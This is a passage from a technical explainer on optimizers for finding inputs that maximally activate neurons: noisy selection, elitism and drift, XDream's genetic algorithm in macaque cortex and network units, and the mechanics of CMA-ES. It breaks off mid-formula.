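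*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even when each estimate is right on average. In the paper's example of three equally good options, the apparent winner looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is (quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*).

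Candidates usually differ in their true responses as well, so only part of the winner's lead is luck. Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, model tournaments using the expected maximum of several random draws. Write $m_t$ for the expected maximum of $t$ draws from a standard normal distribution, $\sigma_f$ for the spread of the true responses and $\sigma_n$ for the spread of the noise. If both are normal, a tournament winner's true response exceeds the population average by

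$$m_t\,\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_n^2}}$$

When $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_n$ are equal, the gain is 71% of what it would be without noise, and half of the winner's apparent lead is due to noise. As the population converges, $\sigma_f$ shrinks while $\sigma_n$ may stay the same, so selection late in a search may depend mostly on noise.

Elitism can keep a candidate indefinitely because of one lucky reading. Suppose the search stores a reading of 2.16 standard deviations for a candidate whose true value is 0. A new candidate whose true value is one standard deviation higher replaces it only if the new reading's error is at least 1.16, which happens about 12% of the time. After 10,000 candidates with a true value of 0, the stored reading would be about 3.85, and the better candidate would replace it only about once in 450 attempts.

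One remedy is to measure the leader again and discard the old reading. The new reading is right on average, so the better newcomer now wins a single comparison 76% of the time. Remeasuring only the leader adds one measurement to a generation of 40. However, the leader's new reading can be low by chance, and any of its rivals can get a high one by chance. If the search measures all 41 candidates afresh in each generation, a leader that is truly one standard deviation better than 40 equal rivals has the highest reading in only about 15% of generations.

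Averaging reduces both errors. The mean of $k$ independent readings has a standard deviation $\sqrt{k}$ times smaller than that of a single reading, but requires $k$ times as many measurements. The last column of the table gives the chance that a truly better candidate, measured equally often, beats a stored winner whose excess equals its expected value.

| Readings per candidate | Measurements for 40 candidates | Winner's expected excess | Chance for a candidate one deviation better |
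|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.16 | 12% |
| 4 | 160 | 1.08 | 44% |
| 16 | 640 | 0.54 | 97% |

With 10,000 image presentations, measuring each candidate 16 times allows only 625 candidates, or 31 generations of 20. XDream took about 300 generations to level off on the CaffeNet unit described earlier, even though that unit gave exact scores. Measuring every candidate once and repeating only the leaders uses fewer measurements. For a generation of 40, taking four more readings of each of the top five requires 60 measurements in total, compared with 200 if every candidate is measured five times. The final average for those five should leave out the first reading, since they were selected partly because of luck in that reading.

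Theorists have disagreed about whether to re-measure a candidate's score. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) contrasts keeping the first measurement with taking a new one whenever the search uses the score, and notes that the value of re-measuring was still unclear. Many later proofs assume re-measuring, including those in *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (2018). Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, found a case where re-measuring does great harm.

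Their test function, LeadingOnes, counts the ones before the first zero in a string of $n$ bits. The algorithm holds one string, makes a mutated copy, and keeps the copy if its reading is at least as high. With probability $q$, noise flips one random bit just before a string is scored. If the algorithm measures the parent again at every step, it can tolerate only noise rates of order $(\log n)/n^2$ before the running time grows faster than any power of $n$. If it keeps the first reading, and mutation also flips one bit, the expected number of steps is at most

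$$\frac{(1+q)\,n^2}{(1-q)^2}+\frac{3q}{2(1-q)}$$

For $n=100$ and noise in half of all measurements, the bound is about 60,000 steps. Without noise it is 10,000.

The difference comes from how often a good string is exposed to noise. Suppose the parent has 80 leading ones out of 100 bits. At $q=0.5$, each new measurement has a 40% chance of flipping one of them. If the tenth bit flips, the parent's reading drops to 9, and a much worse child can replace it. If the reading is stored, the parent runs this risk only once. The stored reading may be too high, but in this model that is easy to repair, because the noise must have turned the first zero into a one. Mutation can make the same change permanently, producing a string whose true score matches the reading.

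This repair is possible because every noisy reading is the true score of some other string. With firing rates, however, an image can get a lucky reading higher than the true response to any image, and then no real improvement can match it. Storing first readings is therefore riskier with a brain cell than on LeadingOnes, especially near the peak. The random image distortions that Fernando and colleagues used are closer to the LeadingOnes case, since each reading is the exact score of a slightly different image.

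### Losing candidates by chance

Stochastic selection can lose a good candidate even when every score is exact. Under roulette-wheel sampling, each of 40 equal candidates has a 36% chance of never being picked in 40 draws. A candidate that scores 5% more than 39 equal rivals still has a 35% chance of being lost. Tournaments protect it better because the winner depends only on which candidate scores higher, not on the size of the lead. The following figures are for a population of 40 filled by 40 tournaments.

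| Tournament size | Chance of losing the best in one generation | Takeover time in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 36% | – |
| 2 | 13% | 7.2 |
| 4 | 2% | 3.6 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 2.4 |

The chance of losing the best candidate is roughly $e^{-t}$ in any large population. Larger tournaments make this loss less likely but fill the population with copies of that candidate sooner. Takeover is also less certain than the formula suggests, because the single copy it starts from may vanish first. Rudolph calculates both the probability and the duration of takeover for several rules that replace one candidate at a time.

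Elitism removes this risk by reserving one place in the population for the best candidate. Saving that candidate in a separate file instead frees the place, but the candidate then has no descendants, and the search may never return to the region around it.

Chance also reduces diversity when there is nothing to select for, a process biologists call genetic drift. Gulayeva and colleagues ran selection alone, without mutation or crossover, on random strings that all had the same score. Under roulette-wheel sampling, 100 strings became identical after 205 generations on average, 200 strings after 394, and 400 strings after 818. The time grows in proportion to the population, so 40 candidates would become identical after only about 80 generations.

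Drift matters for SAE latents because most random inputs give them an activation of exactly zero. A population can then lose much of its variety before it finds an input that activates the latent. Elitism does not help, since there is no best candidate to protect. Stochastic universal sampling does help, and in the same experiment it had preserved every string when the runs stopped at 100,000 generations. But it no longer preserves every candidate if the search ranks them first, because ranking puts tied candidates in an arbitrary order. With linear ranking at $\beta=2$, a quarter of the tied candidates leave no copy in each generation, even with evenly spaced draws.

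Random newcomers restore variety, but most of them waste a measurement, and they are almost never useful after the very start of the search. Suppose a prompt has 12 tokens, 1 token in 100 is suitable at each position, and the score is the number of suitable tokens. If the current prompt has no suitable tokens, a new prompt scores higher 11% of the time, while changing one token helps only 1% of the time. With one suitable token in place, the chances are 0.6% for a new prompt and 0.9% for a changed token. With six in place, changing a token still helps 0.5% of the time, but a new prompt scores higher only about once in 130 billion attempts.

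The problem gets worse with more dimensions. Suppose a neuron's activation increases steadily along one direction in the space of image codes, and codes are drawn from a standard normal distribution. In $d$ dimensions, the best code of typical length scores $\sqrt d$ standard deviations above average, which is 2 in four dimensions and 64 in 4,096. A new random code beats a candidate halfway between the average and this best score 16% of the time in four dimensions, and practically never in 4,096. A small random change to that candidate improves it half the time in either case.

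If two places out of 20 always go to newcomers, a search of 10,000 images spends 1,000 of them this way.

### When there is no partial signal

All these rules depend on scores that carry some information about where better candidates lie. Suppose instead that one input activates the neuron and every other input gives zero. Computer scientists call this a needle in a haystack. If $S$ is the set of possible inputs, Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, gives the best possible expected number of measurements as

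$$\frac{|S|+1}{2}$$

and random sampling without repetition achieves it.

Every measurement returns zero until the search finds the needle, so the results cannot guide the next choice, and the search is equivalent to working through a list of inputs fixed in advance. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, it is on average halfway down a list without repeats. For strings of $n$ bits, that average is $2^{n-1}+0.5$ measurements, and *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) notes that this limit applies to every hill climber and evolutionary algorithm. Repeating an input wastes a measurement, so a population that keeps producing copies does worse than random sampling without repetition.

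Suppose we remove the decoys from the token example and let $x$ and $y$ score zero when apart. Then only one of the 4,950 pairs scores above zero, and random sampling without repetition finds it after about 2,475 attempts on average. The original example is worse for greedy selection because the partial signal is misleading. Random sampling of pairs still takes about 2,475 attempts there, but the beam of 5 never succeeds.

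*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out that a needle function is simple, so needles can't be dismissed as artificial on the grounds that real functions tend to have a simple structure. A full description only has to state that the function is a needle and where the needle is, which takes about $\log_2|S|$ bits. For a 12-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is fewer than 200 bits.

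Neurons usually respond to more than one input, which makes the search easier. If $K$ inputs activate the neuron equally and the rest give zero, the expected number of random attempts falls to $(|S|+1)/(K+1)$. But $K$ may still be a tiny fraction of $|S|$. If a neuron responds only to one two-token phrase, anywhere in a 12-token prompt, the chance that at least one of 77,000 random prompts contains it is about 0.03%.

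No change to the selection rule can solve this, so the experimenter needs either a more informative score or better starting candidates. For an SAE latent, the sum before the threshold may distinguish inputs that all have zero activation. Ranking a dataset first may find an input that already activates the neuron, and the search can start there. This does not contradict the limit, which assumes that the activating input is equally likely to be anywhere. Many neurons are likely to respond to something in ordinary text or photographs, which are a small part of all possible inputs.

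### Matching the remedy to the failure

The failures can look alike because in most of them the best score stops rising. A few quick checks help tell them apart: rerunning the search from another start, measuring the best candidate again, and counting the distinct candidates that remain.

| What the experimenter sees | Likely failure | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wider beam finds a much higher score | The beam dropped a useful part too early | Wider beam, or extend weak candidates before comparing them | One full set of extensions per extra place |
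| Separate runs end at very different scores | Local optima | More runs, keeping the best result | One full search per run |
| Candidates become nearly identical early on | Premature convergence | Weaker selection, crowding or restarts | Slower improvement |
| The winner's score falls when measured again | Lucky reading | Average several readings of the leaders | Fewer candidates |
| The best score falls although scores are exact | Loss of the best candidate | Elitism | One place in the population |
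| Variety shrinks while scores are tied | Drift | Evenly spaced draws without ranking | Almost none |
| Every score is zero | No partial signal | A finer score, or starting points from a dataset | Depends on the network and data available |

EPO's runs on the "example" neuron ended at very different activations, which fits the second row. The network's scores are exact, so measuring them again would not have helped.

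Some remedies interfere with each other. When the target is a biological neuron, elitism requires repeated measurements, which leaves fewer for restarts. Weaker selection delays convergence but makes the search more likely to lose the best candidate, so it works better when one place in each generation is reserved for that candidate.

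## Genetic algorithms that breed images

A search on a living neuron can fail in most of these ways at once, because the readings are noisy, few images can be tested and the response may have many peaks. XDream, the program whose image activated a CaffeNet unit more strongly than the best ImageNet photograph did, combines a genetic algorithm with an image generator. Earlier experiments had used the genetic algorithm to breed three-dimensional shapes.

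### Shapes before pictures

In *A neural code for three-dimensional object shape in macaque inferotemporal cortex*, Yamane, Carlson and colleagues (2008) studied how the brain represents solid objects. They recorded from inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing that matters for recognizing objects. Each candidate was a closed surface made by deforming an ellipsoid. They used shading and a separate picture for each eye to convey depth. A search began with 50 random shapes and usually ran for 8 to 10 generations of 50. The monkey saw each shape five times, so a search over 500 shapes took 2,500 presentations.

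Yamane and colleagues describe selection in two ways. In the results section, they write that shapes with higher responses were more likely to produce descendants. In the methods section, they describe sorting the first 50 shapes by response into ten bins of five. A typical second generation then had 10 new random shapes and four descendants from each bin. Taken literally, this gives the worst shapes as many descendants as the best. The response would affect only how much descendants differed from their parents, since the search altered shapes with strong responses less than those with weak ones. The two accounts would agree if the bins in later generations covered equal ranges of response instead of equal numbers of shapes, because the few shapes in the top bins would then have more descendants each.

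Weak selection suited the experiment because Yamane and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a shape drove the neuron. They argued that a single best shape cannot reveal this. Weaker shapes are also needed, because they show where the response falls off. They described each surface patch with seven numbers for its position, orientation and curvature, and fitted a model that predicts the response from the patches present. Models for 95 of the 250 neurons passed the statistical tests, and these accounted for an average of 32% of the explainable variation in response.

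For some neurons, the whole search ran twice, starting from different random shapes. In one case, both runs converged on shapes with sharp points and indentations at the upper right, although the overall shapes differed. The model fitted to each run predicted the neuron's responses in the other run, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

A search like this can only find shapes that its parameters can describe. Every candidate was a single closed surface in a colour the experimenters had chosen beforehand. Pictures from a learned image generator can vary in colour and texture and contain several objects, but no single entry of an image code corresponds to a named feature. Yamane and colleagues could read a preference for ridges or points from their model, while a winning image code only produces a picture that people have to interpret. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative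 Network Reveals Coding* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) suggests using the two approaches together. If a generated picture excites a neuron more than the best shape does, the shape space was too narrow for that neuron.

### One generation of XDream

XDream's default generator is DeePSiM, which Dosovitskiy and Brox published in 2016. CaffeNet summarizes a photograph as 4,096 activations in a layer called fc6, and DeePSiM learned to rebuild photographs from those numbers by training on more than a million ImageNet photographs. It can turn any list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, including lists that no photograph would produce.

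Ponce and colleagues started each experiment with 40 random grey textures. They found a code for each texture by starting from a code of zeros and adjusting it 125 times, using the generator's gradient, to bring the generated picture closer to the texture. The neuron plays no part in this step, so it does not need a gradient from the brain. From there, one generation runs as follows:

1. Turn the 40 codes into colour pictures of 256 by 256 pixels.
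2. Show each picture once, for a tenth of a second, while the monkey looks at a fixed spot.
3. Take the firing rate from 70 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appears, and subtract the rate from the first 60 milliseconds, before the picture can have had much effect. The result is the score.
4. Copy the ten codes with the highest scores unchanged into the next generation.
5. For each of 30 children, draw two parents from all 40 codes by softmax selection.
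6. Take 75% of the child's entries from one parent and 25% from the other.
7. Give each entry a 25% chance of mutation, which adds a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.75.

The search standardizes the scores before selection, expressing each as the number of standard deviations above or below its generation's average. It then halves these numbers and applies the softmax rule, which is equivalent to using a temperature of $T=2\sigma_s$, where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the 40 scores. The temperature therefore adapts as the scores change during the search and from one neuron to another, so the same setting works for a cell that fires 5 times a second and one that fires 100 times. With normally distributed scores, the best of 40 codes would get about 7% of the parent draws, compared with 2.5% if all codes were equally likely.

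This selection is mild, and most of it comes from protecting the ten codes with the highest readings. Because these codes are measured again in the next generation, a lucky reading protects a code only once. Protecting ten codes also helps a good code survive an unlucky reading. If one code is truly better than 39 equal rivals by one standard deviation of the noise, it gets the highest reading in only about 15% of generations but lands in the top ten in about 62%.

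An experiment ran for up to 250 generations over one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey kept its eyes on the spot. A full-length experiment showed the monkey 10,000 evolved pictures, about 7,500 of them distinct. Ponce and colleagues also showed 40 reference pictures in every generation, which doubled the number of presentations.

XDream's rules vary between versions. In their 2019 preprint, Xiao and Kreiman describe a version for artificial networks that copies no candidates unchanged into the next generation and selects parents much more strictly.

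| Setting | Ponce and colleagues, monkeys | Xiao and Kreiman, network units |
|---|---|---|
| Codes per generation | 40 | 20 |
| Codes copied unchanged | 10 | None |
| Softmax temperature | 2 standard deviations | 0.5 standard deviations |
| Shares from the two parents | 75% and 25% | 50% and 50% |
| Entries mutated | 25% | 50% |
| Standard deviation of a mutation | 0.75 | 0.5 |

At the lower temperature, the best of 20 codes is chosen in nearly half of the parent draws. The two versions' mutations look different but move a code almost the same distance, about 24 in the monkey version and 23 in the other. A network unit gives exact scores, so strict selection does not risk favouring a code that scored well by chance.

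Xiao and Kreiman tuned their settings one at a time on 12 units, keeping changes that improved the result. When they then varied each setting on 40 other units, most values worked about equally well, and even extremely strict selection did only mild harm. The search failed when each generation had only one code, when selection was random, or when there was no mutation. Changing how much each parent contributes made little difference, so they concluded that recombination is not essential. Most of the improvement seems to come from mutating copies of good codes, at least on units without noise.

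### Results in the macaque brain

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments on IT sites in six macaques. Each site was one neuron or a few neurons near the same electrode. The average response to the evolved pictures rose significantly in 45 of the experiments, and the mean rise for each animal was between 25 and 84 spikes per second. Responses to the reference pictures changed little or fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more excitable during the session.

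Natural pictures are a harder comparison than grey textures, which are easy to improve on. The highest response to an evolved picture was significantly greater than the highest response to a natural one in 24 of 46 experiments, and significantly lower in one. The other 21 showed no significant difference.

Even this comparison probably favours the evolved pictures, because it uses the highest single readings. By the end of a search, thousands of readings come from strong evolved pictures and far fewer from the best natural picture, so the evolved pictures have more chances of a high reading by luck. Ponce and colleagues collected better evidence for one neuron, Ri-10. Two days after the search, they tested it with 2,550 natural pictures and the best evolved picture from each of 210 generations, and averaged 10 to 12 readings per picture when comparing categories. The pictures from late generations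 still produced the strongest responses.

Among the natural pictures, Ri-10 responded best to monkeys, and five of the ten that drove it most showed a monkey's head and torso. In three searches on different days, the evolved pictures all showed a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown shape with dark spots. They had some of the same colours and arrangement as the monkey pictures, but were not recognizable photographs of a monkey.

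In one of the few experiments where natural pictures excited a site more than evolved ones, the best photographs showed a member of the animal-care staff, whom the monkeys saw every day, in a protective mask and gown. These photographs evoked four more spikes per second than the evolved pictures, a difference of 3.7% of the site's highest rate. The evolved picture also somewhat resembled this person.

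Nobody knows the best picture for an IT neuron, so Ponce and colleagues also tried XDream in primary visual cortex (V1), where cells respond to edges at particular angles. They used simple striped patterns to measure which angles each of four sites responded to, and ran six searches in total. The angles in the evolved pictures matched the measured angles with an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the data. The match was significant in five of the six searches. V1 is an easier target than IT, but this shows that the search can recover a preference measured by another method.

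In three animals, they also checked whether the evolved pictures could predict responses to new photographs. They ranked the photographs by their similarity to an evolved picture, using the fc6 activations of AlexNet, a network almost identical to CaffeNet. The most similar photographs excited the neurons more than those in the middle or at the bottom of the ranking, and the evolved pictures produced the highest responses.

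Later experiments succeeded somewhat less consistently. In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze* (2021), Rose, Johnson and colleagues ran 252 searches in two macaques with the same kind of generator but a different optimizer, covariance matrix adaptation. In IT, the final pictures evoked stronger responses than the first generation in 71% of searches in one animal and 83% in the other. At sites around the border of visual areas V1 and V2, they did so in 97% and 91% of searches, respectively.

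### Results on network units

Researchers can make comparisons on an artificial network that would take far too long on a living neuron. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) ran the search for 500 generations of 20 pictures and compared the best picture of the last generation with photographs. For the CaffeNet unit from the earlier example, which detects goldfish, that picture produced an activation of 72.42. The best of 10,000 random photographs, as many pictures as the search used, produced 30.67, and the best of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs produced 40.55. The search therefore more than doubled the activation achieved with the same number of random photographs, while scanning 143 times as many photographs raised it by a third.

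They repeated the comparison on 28 layers, four in each of seven networks, with about 100 units per layer. In 26 layers, the evolved pictures were significantly better than both the random sample of 10,000 photographs and the best photograph in ImageNet. The exceptions were the early layers tested in the image classifiers Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where the evolved pictures did not significantly beat even the random sample. Units in early layers usually respond to simple patterns, which many photographs contain, so a search may have less room to improve on them. But XDream's pictures did beat the photographs in the early layers of the other five networks, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

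One of the seven networks was trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet's objects. XDream's images activated neurons in all four of that network's layers more strongly than the best ImageNet photograph did. This matters for brain experiments because a monkey's visual system did not learn from ImageNet either.

Xiao and Kreiman imitated a living neuron by replacing each exact activation with a random spike count that had the right average, scaled so that a good photograph produced about 20 spikes. The genetic algorithm still beat random photographs in four of the five layers they tested, all except fc8, the CaffeNet output layer that contains the goldfish unit. It beat the best ImageNet photograph in only two layers. When a good photograph produced only about 5 spikes, the algorithm still beat ImageNet for around half of the units in every layer except fc8.

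Xiao and Kreiman also tested showing each picture several times and averaging the readings, which meant trying fewer pictures. In the preprint, they report that this did not help the genetic algorithm. Its population already contains many related codes, so a good feature shared by several of them is measured again with each one. Repetition did help an optimizer that estimates slopes from pairs of readings, but that optimizer handled noise worst overall.

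XDream was tested on artificial units whose best pictures were known, to see whether it could find them. One unit responded to horizontal stripes in the centre of the picture and vertical stripes around them, and XDream found that pattern. Other units responded to a pattern in the centre but were suppressed by the same pattern around it, and for these XDream produced pictures with the pattern only in the centre. All these units are much simpler than those in late layers, whose best pictures remain unknown.

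### Different starts, different winners

Xiao and Kreiman repeated searches from ten different sets of random codes to test whether they always ended at the same picture, which would make it a good candidate for the single best input. The final activations varied by less than 10% (one standard deviation), but the pictures differed. Pictures for the same unit usually shared colours and shapes, without matching pixel by pixel.

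These scores are much more consistent than EPO's on the "example" neuron, where the best run reached more than four times the activation of the worst. Restarting XDream therefore adds little to the score. If the standard deviation is 10%, the best of ten runs should score about 15% above the average run, but ten runs require ten times as many pictures. Restarting is mainly useful for producing several different pictures that excite the unit about equally.

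What lies between two such pictures? Xiao and Kreiman took the winning codes $c_1$ and $c_2$ from two runs and measured the activation along the straight line between them:

$$c(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,c_1+\lambda\,c_2,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

The blends activated the units far more than most ImageNet photographs did. In the late layers fc6 and fc8, however, the halfway blend often activated units less than either winning image did.

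The winners may sit on separate peaks with a valley between them, or they may lie on one curved ridge, so that a straight line between them leaves the ridge and comes back to it. Testing curved paths could help decide. If activation stays high along one of them, the two winners belong to the same region. Failing to find such a path would be weaker evidence that they are separate, since there are far too many paths to try.

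A unit could have separate peaks even if it detects only one thing. Ponce and colleagues point out that some visual cells respond equally to the same pattern in several places. A search on such a cell could end with the pattern on the left in one run and on the right in another, and a blend of the two images might show two faint copies that excite the cell less. Other units do respond to unrelated things, such as the cat faces and car fronts mentioned earlier. A weaker response to the blend could occur in either case, so the experimenter has to look at the pictures and test new ones. For the same reason, Ponce and colleagues doubt that every neuron has a single best picture.

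The similar scores also do not show that the runs came close to the maximum. Xiao and Kreiman started some searches from the 20 ImageNet photographs that excited the unit most, and others from the 20 that ranked in the middle or at the bottom. Starting from the middle or bottom photographs worked about as well as starting from random codes. In late layers, starting from the top photographs worked better, but how much better depended on how they turned the photographs into codes.

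Xiao and Kreiman tried two ways to convert a photograph into a code. One adjusted a code until the generated picture matched the photograph's pixels, and the other used the photograph's fc6 activations directly as the code. The ratio $a$ is the final activation divided by the unit's best ImageNet activation. The table gives the difference in median $a$ between searches that started from the best and worst photographs, calculated from the slopes that Xiao and Kreiman report.

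| CaffeNet layer | Codes fitted to pixels | Codes taken from fc6 |
|---|---|---|
| conv2 (early) | 0.02, not significant | 0.09, not significant |
| conv4 (middle) | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| fc6 (late) | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| fc8 (output) | 0.11 | 0.71 |

A difference of 0.71 is large. For a unit like the goldfish detector, whose best photograph gives an activation of about 40, it would be about 29 units. Since random starts did about as well as bad photographs, ten random runs can agree closely and still all end well below what the same search reaches from a better start. Ranking 1.4 million photographs beforehand is impossible for a neuron in a brain experiment but takes little compute for an artificial network, so it makes sense to start the network search from the top photographs.

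### Images that separate two brain areas

A genetic algorithm can maximize any score, including one that combines the responses of several areas. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* (Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues, 2025) used such a score to search for pictures that excite V1 while suppressing V4, a later visual area, and for pictures that do the reverse. It also searched for pictures that excite both areas or suppress both.

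Their targets were models of the human brain, networks they had trained to predict the brain responses of eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs. The responses were recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity through blood flow. On new photographs, the models accounted for 78% of the explainable variation in V1 and 53% in V4. On artificial images, which are closer to what a generator produces, the figures were 61% and 39%.

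The search used DeePSiM and the selection, recombination and mutation settings of Ponce and colleagues, but with 1,000 codes per generation, of which the best 250 survived unchanged. It ran for 500 generations. It first pushed the two predicted responses past set thresholds, then looked for the simplest picture that kept them there. Gifford and colleagues measured simplicity by the picture's size as a compressed PNG file. File size has no useful gradient, which is a reason to use a genetic algorithm even though the models are networks with known weights.

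Lower scores were better, so they added a penalty of $10^{10}$ to the score of every code that was not past both thresholds, to rank it below every code that was. The penalty also skews the choice of parents. If one code in 1,000 passes, standardizing the scores puts it almost 32 standard deviations ahead of the rest. The softmax then makes it about 7 million times as likely to be selected as any other code. It becomes both parents of practically every child, while the other survivors stay in the population but have almost no descendants.

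Each run may therefore descend from the first code to cross the thresholds, or from the first few. Even so, for each goal, ten runs that started from different random codes ended with strikingly similar pictures. Pictures that excited only V1 were covered in a fine, uniform pattern. Those that excited only V4 had several small object-like shapes on a plain background. Pictures that excited both areas had many such shapes packed close together, and those that suppressed both were plain white.

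The winning pictures were more varied for the units that Xiao and Kreiman searched. One likely reason is that Gifford and colleagues used a simplicity rule to choose among pictures that all met the thresholds. Another is that their target was an average over a whole brain area and eight people, which leaves out most of what distinguishes individual neurons. When they repeated the search without the simplicity rule, the pictures were more complex but had the same main features.

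In a second search, each candidate was a set of 50 photographs, and the score measured whether V1 and V4 represented the same photographs as similar to each other. Each generation had 2,400 sets, of which the 200 best survived. Each survivor produced five altered copies, with 1 to 38 of the photographs replaced. The other 1,200 sets in each new generation were random, which added up to 2.4 million measurements over 2,000 generations. As in the earlier examples of random replacement, most of these measurements probably contributed little. That many extra measurements are feasible in a model but would not be in a living brain.

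Gifford and colleagues then checked the models' predictions by scanning six new people as they viewed photographs that the two methods had selected from an existing collection. The responses supported the predictions. The participants did not see the generated pictures, so the evidence that those pictures would separate V1 from V4 in a real brain is indirect.

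## Evolution strategies compared with genetic algorithms

Xiao and Kreiman compared XDream's genetic algorithm with two other methods of searching through image codes. Both keep a single central code and use the activations produced by codes around it to estimate which direction increases activation. Finite differences makes codes in pairs by adding a random displacement to the centre and subtracting the same displacement from it. It then sums the displacements, each weighted by the difference in activation between the two codes in the pair, and moves the centre in the resulting direction. Natural evolution strategies (NES) also draws pairs of codes around the centre, but it uses their activations to widen or narrow the spread of the next codes as well as to move the centre.

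With exact scores, finite differences and NES did worse than the genetic algorithm in CaffeNet's early and middle layers but better in layers fc6 and fc8 and in the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2. With noisy scores, finite differences did worse than the genetic algorithm in all five layers, while NES did about as well in the two output layers and worse in the other three.

Xiao and Kreiman concluded that XDream's performance was probably "locally near-optimal", since it held up under different optimizers, image generators and settings. The word "locally" matters because they had tuned the genetic algorithm by changing one setting at a time, a greedy search that can stop at a local optimum. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, tried a wider range of optimizers and found one that scored far higher.

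### How CMA-ES works

That optimizer was the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). It had already done well on the related problem of finding tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. In *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2019), CMA-ES did better at this than a simple genetic algorithm and two other methods.

CMA-ES stores a description of a cloud of codes instead of the codes themselves. The description consists of a centre $m$, an overall width $\sigma$ called the step size, and a covariance matrix $C$, which records the cloud's shape. In each generation it draws $N$ new codes from a Gaussian distribution, using a rule that Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, writes as

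$$x_k\sim m+\sigma\,\mathcal N(0,C),\qquad k=1,\dots,N$$

When $C$ is the identity matrix $I$, the cloud is equally wide in every direction. CMA-ES ranks the codes by activation and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best $K$:

$$m'=\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,x_{(i)}$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the code with the $i$-th highest activation. The weights add up to 1 and favour the best codes. A common choice keeps half the codes and makes $w_i$ proportional to $\ln(K+\tfrac12)-\ln i$. In a generation of 40, the best code then has a weight of 17%, the tenth 4% and the twentieth 0.1%.

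Suppose codes have just two entries, the centre is at (0, 0), and CMA-ES draws four codes and keeps two. If (1.2, 0.5) has the highest activation and (0.4, −1.0) the second highest, their weights are about 80% and 20%, and the centre moves to about (1.0, 0.2). Only the order of the activations matters, so the centre moves to the same point whether the highest activation is 9 or 90.

The step size depends on whether recent moves agree. As *A parallel implementation of the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy* (2018) explains, moves that keep pointing the same way could have covered the same distance in fewer, longer steps, so $\sigma$ should grow. If the moves cancel each other out, the steps are too long. CMA-ES tracks this with an evolution path $p$, a running sum of recent moves in which older ones gradually fade:

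$$p'=(1-c)\,p+\sqrt{c\,(2-c)\,n_{\mathrm{eff}}}\;C^{-1/2}\,\frac{m'-m}{\sigma}$$

Here $c$ sets how fast old moves fade, and $C^{-1/2}$ removes the effect of the cloud's shape. The number $n_{\mathrm{eff}}=1/\sum_i w_i^2$ corrects for averaging. With the weights above it is about 11, meaning that the weighted average of 20 codes smooths out random differences about as well as a plain average of 11. The new step size is

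$$\sigma'=\sigma\,\exp\!\left(\frac{c}{\delta}\left(\frac{\|p'\|}{\mathbb E\|\mathcal N(0,I)\|}-1\right)\right)$$

where $\delta$ limits how quickly $\sigma$ can change. The denominator is the path length to expect if selection were random, which is about 64 for codes of 4,096 numbers. *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) gives the same rule in words: a longer path than this increases $\sigma$, and a shorter one reduces it.

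Finally, CMA-ES stretches the cloud along directions that have recently led to high scores. With $y_i=(x_{(i)}-m)/\sigma$ and a second evolution path $p_c$ that leaves out the shape correction, the update in its simplest form is

$$C'=(1-c_1-c_2)\,C+c_1\,p_c\,p_c^{\top}+c_2\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,y_i\,y_i^{\top}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are learning rates. This helps when the activation falls steeply in one direction and gently in another. A round cloud has to be narrow enough for the steep direction, so it moves slowly along the gentle one. If the cloud has the same proportions as the hill, Hansen notes, the search becomes equivalent to climbing a perfectly round hill.

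Two variants of CMA-ES reduce the computing time. Diagonal-CMA stretches the cloud of samples only along the axes of the code space, so it needs only one number per axis. Cholesky-CMA keeps the full covariance matrix $C$ but stores it as a factor and updates that factor directly, which avoids a slow decomposition.

A genetic algorithm keeps individual codes, and a good one can survive for many generations, whereas Hansen's standard version of CMA-ES discards every code after one generation. This limits the harm when noise inflates the measured response to a code, because that code contributes at most 17% of a single move of the search distribution's mean. In XDream's genetic algorithm, the same code passes unchanged into the next generation and probably becomes a parent of several others.

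A disadvantage of CMA-ES is that it samples from a single distribution with only one centre. A genetic algorithm can keep codes on two separate peaks for a while, but CMA-ES averages them and may move its centre into the valley between. Xiao and Kreiman found that halfway blends of codes activated units in late layers only weakly, which suggests that this could happen.

### Testing the optimizers on network units

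Wang and Ponce began with 12 optimizers from Nevergrad, a software library, all with their default settings. Each search could score 3,000 images, about as many as a monkey sees in one of their sessions. The targets were units in five layers each of AlexNet and a ResNet trained to resist misleading images. To imitate noisy neurons, they replaced each activation $r$ with

$$\max\big(0,\,(1+\alpha\varepsilon)\,r\big)$$

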